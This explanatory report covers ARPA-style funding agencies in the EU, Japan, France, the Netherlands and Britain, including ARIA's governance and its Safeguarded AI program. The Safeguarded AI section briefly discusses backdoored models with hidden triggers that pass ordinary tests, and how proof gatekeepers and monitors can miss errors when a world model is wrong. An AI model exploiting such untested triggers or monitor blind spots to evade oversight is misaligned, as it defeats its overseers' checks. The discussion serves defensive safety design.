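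After leaving in May 2024, Arzimanoglou said in Science Business' *Former programme manager warns of Commission bureaucrats tightening their grip* (2024) that Commission officials were trying to "restrict the independence of the programme manager", and that program managers were turning into project managers. In 2023 the Commission had moved the EIC's strategy staff out of EISMEA, the EU agency that distributes the EIC's money, and back into one of its own departments. Five departments helped oversee the EIC.

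The Commission had some reason to step in. The EIC had begun buying stakes in startups, which requires vetting that grant officials had little experience with, and companies waited months for their money. The European Parliament threatened to block the EIC's funding over the delays. But these problems arose in the investment fund, so tighter control over the people who choose research topics would not have fixed them.

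Arzimanoglou's main evidence for giving managers independence is that the EIC funded biomanufacturing for health about three years before the EU made the field a priority. This is a single case that he chose and was responsible for, and the United States had set the same priority two years before the EU did. His account of the reorganization is more useful than his account of its effects, because as a former manager he is well placed to know who had to approve his work.

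### What the EIC's board and the auditors have found

The EIC's own board agrees with him about the direction. Its *Towards an expanded and enhanced EIC* recommended "ARPA style operations", including Challenge-driven programs, active portfolio management and more power for program managers. The board offered this as advice, without comparing projects that managers had shaped with projects they hadn't.

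The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, could provide a more independent view, but its plans only partly cover the question. Its *2026+ Work Programme* lists a special report on the EIC for 2027, which will assess how the people involved reach decisions. It will also cover the EIC Fund, which invests in startups and is the part of the EIC where managers have the least say. A second report planned for 2027, on the governance of Horizon Europe, will look for bottlenecks in decision-making and might be more relevant to the managers' work.

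The auditors have already commented on the Commission's plans for the next research budget. In the European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2026* (2026), they did not take up the managers' powers, but three of their points matter for any attempt to copy the ARPA model:

- Most of the proposed performance indicators count outputs, such as the number of companies supported. The auditors consider this insufficient for judging performance.
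- The Commission wants to pay most grants as lump sums or in other ways that don't depend on a team's actual costs. The auditors warned that for early-stage technology it may be complicated to link payments to milestones.
- Research spending already has a high error rate. In the auditors' 2024 sample, 26 of 99 research payments contained errors they could put a figure on, mostly in the cost of staff.

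The second point is the most awkward for the Commission, because it also wants to fund risky projects in stages. Staged funding requires measurable goals, which Azoulay and colleagues made a condition of the ARPA model. The error rate helps explain why EU officials are reluctant to let one person commit public money on her own judgment.

### The plan for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed the next version of Horizon Europe, worth €175 billion over seven years. The Commission promised more "ARPA" elements at the EIC, which would support risky projects in stages or discontinue them, depending on how program managers assessed their potential. The EIC's budget would more than triple to €34.5 billion (Science Business, 2025).

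The legal text is more cautious than this promise. The table compares the managers' present role with the Commission's proposal and with the text that member state governments drew up in June 2026, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026).

| Decision | Manager's role now | Plans for 2028–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a Challenge | Proposes it; others endorse it | Develops and oversees Challenges, but calls still have to appear in the work program |
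| Choice of projects in a Challenge | Chooses a portfolio with outside evaluators | Supervises a portfolio; outside experts may still make up the whole evaluation committee |
| Transition grants | Observes the jury | Can recommend follow-up funding without a call; outside experts advise |
| Ending a project | Little discretion | Assesses whether it should continue; contracts have to allow termination |

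The Commission's proposal would require contracts to allow termination if a project is unlikely to reach its goals on time or at all. This would be an improvement, because otherwise a funder can't easily stop paying a team that has kept to its contract. But the clause doesn't give the decision to the program manager. SwissCore, a Swiss liaison office for research in Brussels, expects managers to recommend ending projects (*EIC set to receive a bigger cheque as of 2028*). At ARPA-E the manager's recommendation is nearly always enough to end a project, but at the EIC that would depend on whether officials got into the habit of agreeing.

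The Council's rule on Transition grants is the clearest example of giving influence to an individual manager. If the cement scientist saw a promising result in an EU-funded project, she could recommend money for the next step without waiting for a competition. The outside experts would only advise, so in principle she could persuade the Commission to go ahead despite their doubts. She couldn't use the rule for a researcher whom the EU had never funded.

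The Council also added a sentence to the preamble about supporting projects in stages or discontinuing them, within portfolios that program managers oversee. A preamble explains a law's purpose but creates no powers by itself. The Council left the budget figures and the criteria for judging proposals out of its agreed position. It still has to negotiate the law with the European Parliament, and the new rules would apply from January 2028.

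Meanwhile, the EIC is testing the approach in a pilot called Advanced Innovation Challenges. The pilot began in 2026 with 20 feasibility projects, and the EIC expects ten of them to go on to prototypes and demonstrations in 2027, according to StartupCafe's *Fonduri europene 2027*. Cutting half the projects is much tougher than anything ARPA-E did in its early years. But if the EIC always keeps half, it limits the program manager's discretion. A manager free to choose might keep three projects after a bad year and fifteen after a good one.

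The pilot is also tiny. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €1.8 billion deep tech plan, boosts women-led innovation schemes* puts it at €25 million, about 1.4 percent of the EIC's 2027 work program. Success on that scale would not show that ten or fifteen people could manage the €34.5 billion the Commission wants, which is about €4.9 billion a year if spread evenly. The EIC has been recruiting up to six more managers. If all of them were additions to the existing ten, each manager would oversee about €300 million a year. ARPA-H had about $100 million per manager in 2024, which was already high. Much of the EIC's money would go to investments that other people manage, so the comparison overstates the load, but the load would probably still be heavy.

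Recruits can't be sure how long the job will last or what powers they will have. The European Innovation Council's *Call for expression of interest* (2025) offered a two-year appointment with a possible extension of up to three years. The extension depends partly on negotiations with the member states and Parliament over the next budget and "the role of EIC Programme Managers". An expert who gives up a laboratory for the post could therefore leave before programme managers get the new powers.

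### ImPACT and Moonshot in Japan

Japan's government went further in 2014 with ImPACT, a five-year program modeled on DARPA. The Cabinet Office set broad themes and invited candidates for program manager to propose their own programs, so it judged the person and the idea together. It appointed twelve managers in 2014 and four more in 2015. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, an existing research funder, employed them and handled the contracts.

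Each ImPACT manager chose the performers for one government-approved program, and could later move money between them or drop a team. These are the central powers of the ARPA model, and an EIC manager has neither outright. ImPACT had ¥55 billion for 16 managers, an average of about ¥3.4 billion each. Because each ran only one program, they could follow the work far more closely than someone with 300 projects.

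But ImPACT was a single fixed-term fund that closed in March 2019. Its managers mostly started and finished together, whereas a new manager at DARPA can learn from colleagues and build on an earlier program.

Its successor, the Moonshot program, has a different structure. The government sets long-term goals, most of them for 2050, such as a quantum computer that corrects its own errors, or control over extreme weather. It agreed on the first goals in 2020 and had ten by the end of 2023. Several funding agencies share the work. Each goal has a program director who oversees a group of program managers, each of whom leads a large project.

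Moonshot kept the title of program manager from ImPACT but changed the job. Many Moonshot managers are senior scientists who take part in the research they manage. A materials scientist in this position would run a large consortium that might include her own laboratory. She would know the science extremely well, but she would be less free to shut down the approach she had spent her career on. The program director can be more detached, and outside reviews in the third and fifth years give the agencies a chance to end projects. The choice between rival approaches is therefore made one level above the program manager.

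A goal for 2050 is also a poor milestone. A manager has to break it into targets for the next three years, and a project can meet all of them without making the final goal much more likely. A comparison like Goldstein and Kearney's for ARPA-E would be the most informative evidence on either Japanese program. Without one, ImPACT is a good example of how to give managers the powers inside an existing system, but not evidence that those powers produced better research.

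### Why France and the Netherlands looked at separate agencies

In June 2026, Times Higher Education reported that a task force commissioned by the French finance ministry and the German research ministry had proposed a "dedicated ARPA-like entity". The task force had 16 members, drawn from funding bodies and venture capital. France could instead have appointed program managers within France 2030, its existing €54 billion innovation fund, as the EU did at the EIC.

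The task force called autonomy non-negotiable. It wanted the agency to be free from political instructions and its managers to be able to "allocate funds quickly on [their] conviction". Managers would serve for three to five years, outside the civil service's hiring rules, on pay that could compete with industry. Of these conditions, EIC managers have only the limited term. The agency would work closely with SPRIND and open "within months, not years".

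These recommendations would give French managers more individual power than managers at SPRIND, who leave most choices to boards and juries. If France copied SPRIND's organization but expected managers to fund projects on their own judgment, it would have to decide who could overrule them.

The French finance and research ministers publicly backed the recommendations, but the government had not officially announced the agency when the task force published them. A minister's support at a technology conference also does not amount to a law exempting managers from hiring rules.

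In January 2026 the Dutch government was still exploring a National Agency for Disruptive Innovation, and had commissioned Renaissance Philanthropy to compare six ARPA-style agencies. *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), the resulting report, mainly warns that agencies return to ordinary grant-making when committees take decisions away from program managers. The EIC's experience fits this warning, but the report covered only separate agencies, so it couldn't test whether program managers do worse inside an existing funder.

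The Dutch still had to settle the agency's legal form, how it could pay competitive salaries, whether it needed exemptions from Dutch or EU law, and how much civil servants should set up before a director arrived. Officials who write the hiring and contracting rules first may leave the director with the committees the agency was supposed to avoid, but a director who has to set up everything herself may spend her first year unable to sign a contract.

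## ARIA: the British agency, its legal freedoms and its record so far

Britain settled most of ARIA's legal position before the agency opened. Parliament passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in 2022, and ARIA started work in January 2023 with the kind of freedoms that SPRIND waited four years to get. Parliament also didn't limit ARIA to a particular field, so it can fund anything from crop genetics to AI hardware.

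ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, had helped set up ARPA-E. Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded him in February 2026, had run one of DARPA's offices. The founding chair was Matt Clifford, a startup investor who has advised two British governments on AI.

### What the Act allows

The Act lets ARIA give extra weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure", in a passage the agency quotes in its 2025–26 annual report. A funder without such a clause has to defend each failure against the charge of wasting public money, so it may prefer safe projects or disguise failures. Clifford told a House of Lords committee in November 2024 that ARIA would be comfortable if all but one of its early programs missed their objectives (Science and Technology Committee, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, 2024, transcript).

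The drawback is that failures are then weak evidence of how well ARIA chooses programs. Suppose it runs 15 programs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a breakthrough. The chance that none succeeds is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. If ARIA chose badly and each program had only a 3 percent chance, the figure would be about 63 percent. Parliament could see no breakthroughs after a decade and still not know whether ARIA had chosen badly or been unlucky.

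The Act also frees ARIA from public procurement rules, which generally make public bodies advertise large contracts and let companies compete for them. ARIA can choose a company directly and sign quickly, whereas SPRIND had to keep its validation contracts small to avoid an open tender. But open tenders protect the public against favoritism and inflated prices, and the ARPA model already leaves the choice of whom to fund to very few people. ARIA still holds open competitions for much of its funding.

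The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a public body's records, is harder to defend. Successive governments argued that handling requests would slow down a small agency. But at the hearing recorded in *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, pointed out that DARPA has to answer such requests. Clifford replied that ARIA publishes a great deal anyway, and that it would be worse if ARIA were subject to the law but less open than it is today.

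Britain does not have to choose between the two, however. ARIA can reasonably say that it publishes voluntarily. For its program on ways to cool the climate, it released the teams' proposals and contracts. But it also decides what to leave out. Researchers who wanted reviewers' scores for rejected applicants, for example, would depend on ARIA's goodwill. Even if freedom of information law covered ARIA, a request might not get them the scores, since public bodies can withhold some confidential material, but ARIA would have to give a reason for refusing.

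ARIA also has a less noticed financial freedom. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA doesn't ask the Treasury or its sponsoring ministry to approve each program. It draws money when it needs it, in discussions Clifford described as "finance-to-finance". Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former minister, asked several times whether the Treasury used these discussions to question ARIA's choices. Clifford and Gur said that it hadn't, and that nobody had asked them for savings when other public bodies were looking for them. Clifford credited civil servants with respecting the spirit of the Act as well as its wording, which suggests that a less friendly Treasury could make ARIA's work harder without changing the law.

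The Act gives ARIA's leaders other protections, including one against the agency's early closure. The chair proposes new chief executives, and ministers can refuse consent only on national security grounds. The science minister sets the chief executive's pay, and Fisher's salary is between £380,000 and £385,000 a year.

### From an opportunity space to funded teams

ARIA hires Programme Directors in groups, roughly every two years, for terms of three to five years. It started with eight, three-quarters of them from mainly academic backgrounds, and then looked for entrepreneurs and people from industry to balance them. By September 2025 it had 16. For the second group, Gur introduced a rule that new directors must come up with at least one other idea before pursuing the one they arrived with, so that they wouldn't simply run the program they already had in mind.

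A director first defines an "opportunity space", a broad area of research that ARIA considers important, neglected and ready for a breakthrough. Director Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer with startup experience, chose computers that borrow principles from nature. He then narrowed his space to a thesis, the argument for one program. ARIA publishes each thesis and invites comments before it commits money.

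Bramhavar's target was AI hardware that costs a thousandth as much as the best current systems and uses a thousandth of the energy. He chose the figure after talking to AI companies and the large firms that run data centers. They indicated that an improvement of that size would make them reconsider their supply chains, and it was far beyond anything they were attempting.

Next, the director has to get the program approved inside ARIA. Gur told the Science and Technology Committee that it has to pass four tests:

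- Success could transform a field or an industry.
- The program differs from what other funders already support.
- The goal is clear enough for applicants to know what ARIA wants.
- The director has dealt responsibly with regulation, governance and ethics.

The second test came when Kathy Willis, a peer and plant scientist, noted that the Gates Foundation had already paid for research similar to some of ARIA's work on plants. Gur answered that ARIA's program had the bolder aim of building a synthetic working part of a plant cell that the plant would keep and that could pass between plants of the same species.

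ARIA set itself a target of seven new programs for 2025–26 and approved eight. Such a target is slightly awkward because it gives managers a reason to approve weak programs at the step meant to reject them.

After approval, ARIA publishes a call for proposals. Outside reviewers advise on the applications, the Programme Director selects the teams, which ARIA calls "Creators", and the chief executive signs off on major awards. Gur described cases in which a reviewer couldn't understand why ARIA would turn down the leading figure in a field, but the director preferred a postdoctoral researcher whose idea fitted the programme better. ARPA-E's managers can also choose against reviewers' advice. A count like Goldstein and Kearney's would show how often ARIA's directors do so.

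Directors review every team each quarter and rate it red, amber or green. Within six months of starting, Bramhavar decided that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. ARIA has also expanded his work, announcing £50 million in February 2026 for a Scaling Inference Lab, where startups can try out new AI hardware in full-size computer racks.

Peers asked Gur what would happen to a project that could reach only a hundredfold improvement. He said Bramhavar would go back to the reason for the original target, and would probably stop or redirect the project if the smaller gain wouldn't change what companies did. But Clifford added that ARIA might never find out whether a technology was 10, 100 or 1,000 times better, because proving it would take far more money than the agency has. If so, the target helps directors choose ambitious teams but is much less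 useful for deciding which ones to stop. Directors need smaller milestones for that, which a team can reach or miss within a year or two.

Gur told MPs in 2025 that ARIA probably needed at least a dozen opportunity spaces, and perhaps 20 in its first decade, but he saw a risk of spreading the agency too thinly. In August 2026 ARIA merged its 14 spaces into seven. It had already begun to add second programs to existing spaces, including one on treating the brain through the skull, without surgery. Broader spaces could make it easier for a new director to build on an earlier program.

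### Spending, staff and the auditors' findings

ARIA's accounts show an agency that has moved from signing contracts to paying for research.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £30.7m | £152.3m |
| Research and development spending | £16.5m | £128.5m |
| New funding agreements | £295m | £221m |
| Active funding agreements at year's end | £295m | £514m |
| Staff at year's end | 53 | 86 |
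| Staff turnover | 7.5% | 17.3% |

By March 2026, ARIA had 15 programs and was supporting more than 200 teams. In the latest year, universities received 38 percent of new funding, nonprofits 29 percent and companies 21 percent.

In September 2025, Onwurah asked whether MPs should worry that ARIA had spent only £16.5 million on research and had almost £600 million left. Gur said the agency had already committed far more than it had spent, since its programs pay teams over several years. Research spending then rose almost eightfold in a year, which supports his answer. Clifford blamed long notice periods for much of the early delay. ARIA couldn't legally exist without a finance chief, and the person it wanted had to work out her notice first.

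ARIA spent about £32 million less than its limit in 2025–26. It argues that an agency free to stop projects shouldn't try to spend its whole budget. This is sensible, but contracts that start late can also cause an underspend, and the total doesn't show how much came from stopped projects and how much from late contracts.

ARIA's directors should at least have time to know their teams. If the agency still had 16 directors in 2025–26, it spent less than £10 million per director that year, below ARPA-E's figure for 2017 and far below ARPA-H's for 2024. Their workload will grow as more of the £514 million in active agreements reaches the teams.

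The staff turnover figure includes people whose fixed-term contracts or secondments ended, and directors are supposed to leave after a few years, so its rise is less worrying than it looks. Changes at the top have been more disruptive. Gur and the finance chief stepped down within six weeks of each other in early 2026, and a board member resigned in May. ARIA now lists changes in key personnel among its main operational risks. Its model also makes each program depend on its director. Work on a program about collective decision-making has paused because its director is on extended leave.

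The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies for Parliament, found that ARIA's accounts were accurate in all material respects and that ARIA had spent the money on the purposes Parliament intended. His audit opinion does not cover whether the research was worth the money.

ARIA's internal auditor, Forvis Mazars, examined four areas and gave three of them its highest rating, including the controls for monitoring programs. It gave the fourth, the diversity of job applicants, the next rating down. Yet ARIA has added "Portfolio management too passive" to its list of strategic risks. The high rating for monitoring doesn't rule out this risk, because an auditor can confirm that a director reviews each project on time even if the director never stops one. ARIA has introduced annual reviews of whole programs in response to the risk.

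### Ethics, regions and American partners

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether anyone outside the management could stop an ARIA project on ethical grounds. Nobody can, although the climate cooling program has an oversight committee of international experts, who advised Gur on every proposal that ARIA planned to fund. They can also criticize the program in public at any time without permission. The board's own ethics committee only makes recommendations.

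Gur argued that a committee with a veto would become cautious and settle for whatever all its members could accept. Azoulay and colleagues make the same argument against letting panels choose projects, but it is weaker for ethics than for science. When a risky research project fails, the funder mostly loses its own money, whereas an ethical mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Giving the experts the power to speak publicly is a reasonable compromise as long as they use it and ARIA has reason to fear their criticism.

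MPs also complained that too much of the money goes to the richest part of England. In 2025–26, 32 percent of new funding went to London, 28 percent to the East of England, which includes Cambridge, and 9 percent to the South East, which includes Oxford. The West Midlands, where Gardner has her seat, received 1 percent. Gur had told MPs that directors were making extra trips to other regions to find researchers. But only three of the eight programs approved in 2025–26 met ARIA's target for geographic diversity during their preparation. Fisher admitted to peers in September 2026 that the agency was not yet where it wanted to be.

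At the same hearing, Paul Drayson, a former science minister, challenged her to explain why most of ARIA's "Activation Partners" were American. These partners are nine investors, accelerators and other organizations that help researchers turn results into companies or new institutions. Drayson feared that they would become "acquisition partners" who would help foreign investors buy the best of ARIA's inventions, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

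Fisher replied that the partners have to set up operations in Britain and spend all of ARIA's money there. She thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from. She also said that keeping science companies in the country was not ARIA's responsibility alone.

Her answer covers only part of Drayson's concern. The rules control where a partner spends ARIA's money, but not where a company moves after it succeeds. One partner, the American investor Fifty Years, has supported 86 scientists and engineers in Britain, who have founded 26 companies. These have raised just over £7.5 million in total, an average of about £290,000 each, so most are probably too young to show who is right. ARIA could help settle the argument by recording, over the next decade, where each company has its headquarters and who owns its patents.

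### The chair's move to Anthropic

In September 2025, Malthouse asked what would stop a Programme Director from leaving to join a company to which she had just given £10 million. Gur admitted that ARIA had no rule against this yet. He said it was writing a policy, which he planned to take to the board within about a month, and that he didn't expect the first directors to leave for at least 18 months. A year later, the chair's outside job caused trouble.

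Clifford's term had been due to run until August 2030. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a post at Anthropic, the American AI company that develops Claude. According to a letter to Onwurah from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), they decided he could do both jobs under certain conditions. Under safeguards agreed in August, Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody would use information from his work at ARIA to benefit the company.

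The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to the minister for AI in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's published letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the post a "global lobbying role" and said that holding it while chairing an agency that funds a lot of AI research was a clear conflict of interest. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what safeguards protected commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

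Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He wrote that he didn't want his new job to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". The next day, Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah still had questions about the conflict. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) said in its full headline that the safeguards had lasted five days, apparently counting from the public announcement, though officials had agreed them in August. On 8 September, Fisher told peers that she understood the concern but that ARIA had played no part in the decision.

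McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November, under stricter conditions, to allow an orderly handover. ARIA and Anthropic must not agree any partnership in that time. Clifford must stay out of funding decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly, and must not use his position to help the company raise money or attract publicity. ARIA has to report to the government every two weeks on how it applies these rules. McDonald's ministry, the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, now sponsors ARIA and is responsible for finding Clifford's successor. McDonald wrote that it would start the search during the handover.

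The conflict was real, but ARIA's structure limited the possible harm. The board doesn't choose programs or projects, so Clifford could not have steered a grant toward Anthropic on his own. He did have influence over the people who make those choices, because the chair sets the chief executive's objectives and appoints the other executives on the board. In 2025–26 the board also discussed budgets, new initiatives and ARIA's plans for AI in research.

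Recusal works best for an occasional conflict, such as a single grant to a former colleague. Much of ARIA's work involves AI, including its programs on cheaper hardware, on trust between AI agents and on Safeguarded AI. A chair who recused themselves from every decision that might affect an AI company would have missed a large part of the job. The government could have reached that conclusion in August, before the appointment became public.

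The problem is likely to recur in milder forms. ARIA wants board members who know current research firsthand, and in AI many of those people work for companies. Board member Max Jaderberg is chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind, also part of Alphabet, is an Activation Partner, although it receives no money from ARIA. The agency publishes its board members' interests, so outsiders can spot a possible conflict, but they can't use freedom of information law to ask ARIA how it handled one. They would have to ask the ministry, where McDonald has told officials to look for ways to strengthen the rules.

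## Safeguarded AI as designed in 2024: proof-based safety for AI systems

ARIA's second program, Safeguarded AI, set out to build AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of how safe they are. The program has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its first Programme Director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad" who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy.

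*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the program's thesis, begins with the limits of testing. Developers usually try a model on a set of questions, or ask skilled users to provoke it into doing something unsafe. These tests can establish that a problem exists, but passing them reveals little about the inputs nobody tried. A model with a hidden trigger like the ones in IARPA's TrojAI program would pass any test that didn't contain the trigger. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, under any starting conditions in a defined range, the chance of an unsafe result is at most some stated percentage.

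### From a world model to a working controller

One of the applications in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) is balancing an electricity grid. Under Dalrymple's plan, a grid operator would get an AI controller in five steps:

1. Experts and AI build a world model, a mathematical description of the grid and whatever affects it. Copies of a general-purpose AI model, limited to roughly human ability, read papers and measurements and propose pieces of the model. Engineers review every change, as programmers review each other's code.
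2. People agree on a specification. One of Dalrymple's examples puts a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the controller harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.
3. An AI proposes a controller, along with a proof certificate showing that it meets the specification in the world model. This AI could be far more capable than any human, because nobody has to take its word for anything.
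4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. If the proof fails, the program returns an error or a counterexample, and the AI tries again.
5. The gatekeeper lets the controller run only if the proof passes. Afterwards, monitors compare data from the real grid with the world model and look for differences.

Dalrymple also uses "gatekeeper" for this whole workflow. The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, so that people can trust the result without trusting the AI that produced it. A basic proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, few enough for experts to read in full. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) warns that audits of this kind can still miss something.

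### A proof in one line of arithmetic

Suppose an AI controller runs an industrial plant whose risk level starts at 1. According to the world model, the level doubles at each step with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. A level of 100 or more is unsafe, and the specification allows at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching an unsafe level.

Simulations can't fully settle this, because "ever" includes runs longer than any simulation. But the AI can submit a very short certificate, which is that the expected level never changes. If the level is now x, its expected value after the next step is

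(1/3 × 2x) + (2/3 × x/2) = x.

To see why this is enough, imagine running the plant many times and stopping each run as soon as it reaches 100. The average level over all the runs cannot rise above 1. If more than 1 percent of the runs reached 100, those runs alone would add more than 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the average, and no run can contribute less than zero. So the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale, and Dalrymple includes certificates based on supermartingales in his list of types.

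The exact chance is a little lower. The level only doubles or halves, so the first unsafe value it can reach is 128, which takes seven more doublings than halvings. The chance of ever getting one doubling ahead is (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2. The chance of ever getting seven ahead is therefore (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

If the engineers misjudged the plant and the true probability of doubling is 0.4, the chance of getting one doubling ahead becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3. The chance of reaching 128 becomes (2/3)⁷, or about 5.9 percent, which is almost six times the limit. The proof is still valid and the checker correctly accepted it, but the world model was wrong.

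### "Guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple's plan belongs to a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named and defined. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who became Safeguarded AI's Scientific Director, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. All the approaches combine a world model, a specification and a verifier, which is whatever produces the guarantee. The authors rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of them:

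| | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | People's intuitive judgments | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

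The plant has a strong verifier, but its world model and specification are intermediate at best. The 5.9 percent figure shows why a strong verifier can't make up for weaknesses in the other two.

The definition of "guaranteed safe" is also looser than the term suggests. A system can meet it if its estimate of the risk would become correct with unlimited computing power. This property is useful, but a grid operator who hears "guaranteed" probably expects a stronger assurance.

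### Three areas and £59 million

Dalrymple divided the program into three technical areas (TAs), each designed to refute a claim that he expected from skeptics.

| Area | Claim to refute | What the teams would build | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A language for world models and specifications, a proof checker, and tools for using them | Up to £21.1m |
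| TA2 Machine Learning | Provably safe systems can't compete economically | AI that helps write world models, searches for proofs and trains verifiable controllers | £19m |
| TA3 Applications | Nobody would use them | Systems for energy, transport, telecoms and healthcare | – |

The Scaffolding total has three parts. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, split among 10 to 16 projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for the software and its user interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. Innovate UK Business Connect also lists £3.4 million for research on how people should agree on specifications, which Dalrymple had first placed under Machine Learning.

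The Machine Learning figure comes from ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. Up to five teams would share £1 million to write full proposals, and one nonprofit would then receive £18 million. These two areas account for about £40 million, leaving about £19 million for Applications and any later rounds.

Scaffolding teams would publish their work openly, but Machine Learning would operate under strict secrecy. Dalrymple reasoned that a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. This justifies tight security, and possibly a single organization. But having only one team took away one of a program manager's main powers, the ability to move money from a stuck team to a rival. ARIA later cancelled the Machine Learning area.

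By the end of the program, Dalrymple wanted an AI system with a safety guarantee to outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, in both results and robustness. The use should be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. He preferred fields where scientists already understand the basics and operators have an existing method for comparison. After feedback on his first draft, he moved early Applications work ahead of most of the software work so that users' needs could shape the software.

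### HACMS: what DARPA proved, and what it assumed

Formal verification had already worked on a smaller problem. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) rebuilt the software of drones and other vehicles so that hackers couldn't take control of them. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines "high assurance" as software that works correctly and has suitable safety and security properties. The main account is *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive, and her two co-authors worked at DARPA.

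The program had three 18-month phases. Its teams worked on an open-source quadcopter and then applied their methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers repeatedly attacked the vehicles, usually for six weeks at a time and with full access to the source code.

| Stage | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | Study the original vehicles and their code | They found serious flaws in every vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight |
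| Phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter wirelessly | They couldn't break in |
| Phase 2 | Control the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera software | They destroyed the camera software but couldn't affect the flight |
| Phase 3 | Load malicious software as a disloyal mechanic, or hide it in a camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

In the first phase, the team proved that the quadcopter's software was free of memory errors, which hackers often exploit. They also proved that the quadcopter ignored any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials, and that its motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. In the second phase, the team used seL4, a verified operating system core, to isolate the flight controls from the unverified camera software.

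The proofs assumed working hardware and did not cover physical attacks. An enemy could also still jam the radio, because the third proof covered only messages that arrived. The team deliberately left the camera software unverified, because real vehicles will always contain some unverified code.

The proofs don't explain all of the improvement. The original quadcopter had no security, so any competent redesign would have made it much harder to take over. The second phase is better evidence that the proofs helped, because the attackers already had access to the computer and still couldn't reach the flight controls.

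HACMS also had an easier task than Safeguarded AI. Its proofs covered how the software would handle memory and messages, which engineers can describe precisely. To prove that a drone is unlikely to hurt anyone, they would also need a mathematical description of wind, buildings and people.

Congress was interested enough to order the Defense Department to study the program's methods, as Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, notes.

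### If the world model is wrong

Most of the objections below come from supporters of Safeguarded AI, in their own wording. The most basic, raised by Dalrymple and colleagues, is that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. In the example, changing one probability from 0.33 to 0.4 broke the guarantee.

Their first reply is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose the plant's engineers know only that the probability of doubling is at most 0.4. They can demand a proof that covers the whole range. The original certificate fails, because at 0.4 the expected level rises by 10 percent per step, but the AI can submit a different one. This one uses a number that starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the level doubles, and is divided by 1.5 whenever the level halves. At 0.4 the number's expected value stays the same, because (0.4 × 1.5) + (0.6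 ÷ 1.5) = 1, and at lower probabilities it falls. When the level reaches 128, the number is 1.5⁷, or about 17.1, so the chance of reaching that level is at most 1/17.1, about 5.9 percent.

The controller therefore exceeds its 1 percent limit, and the gatekeeper correctly rejects it. But this works only if somebody thought 0.4 was possible. Engineers could use a wider range as a precaution, but at 0.5 the level is certain to reach 100 eventually, so a world model with too wide a range would rule out controllers that are actually safe.

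Another option is to certify the controller for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a proven guarantee holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1 percent chance of error at each of 100 steps, that minimum is only about 90 percent, so doubts about the model would matter far more than the 1 percent in the proof. Shorter periods help a great deal. Over the plant's first ten steps, the chance of reaching 100 is about 0.1 percent according to the wrong model and 0.4 percent in reality, both within the limit. After those steps, the operator would have to verify the controller again from the current level or switch to a safe backup.

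A monitor watching one plant would usually detect the model's error too late. Even over 200 steps, the model predicts about 67 doublings and the real plant would average 80, a difference only about twice the normal variation due to chance. Runs that become unsafe do so after 35 steps on average. A monitor that combined data from many similar plants could do much better.

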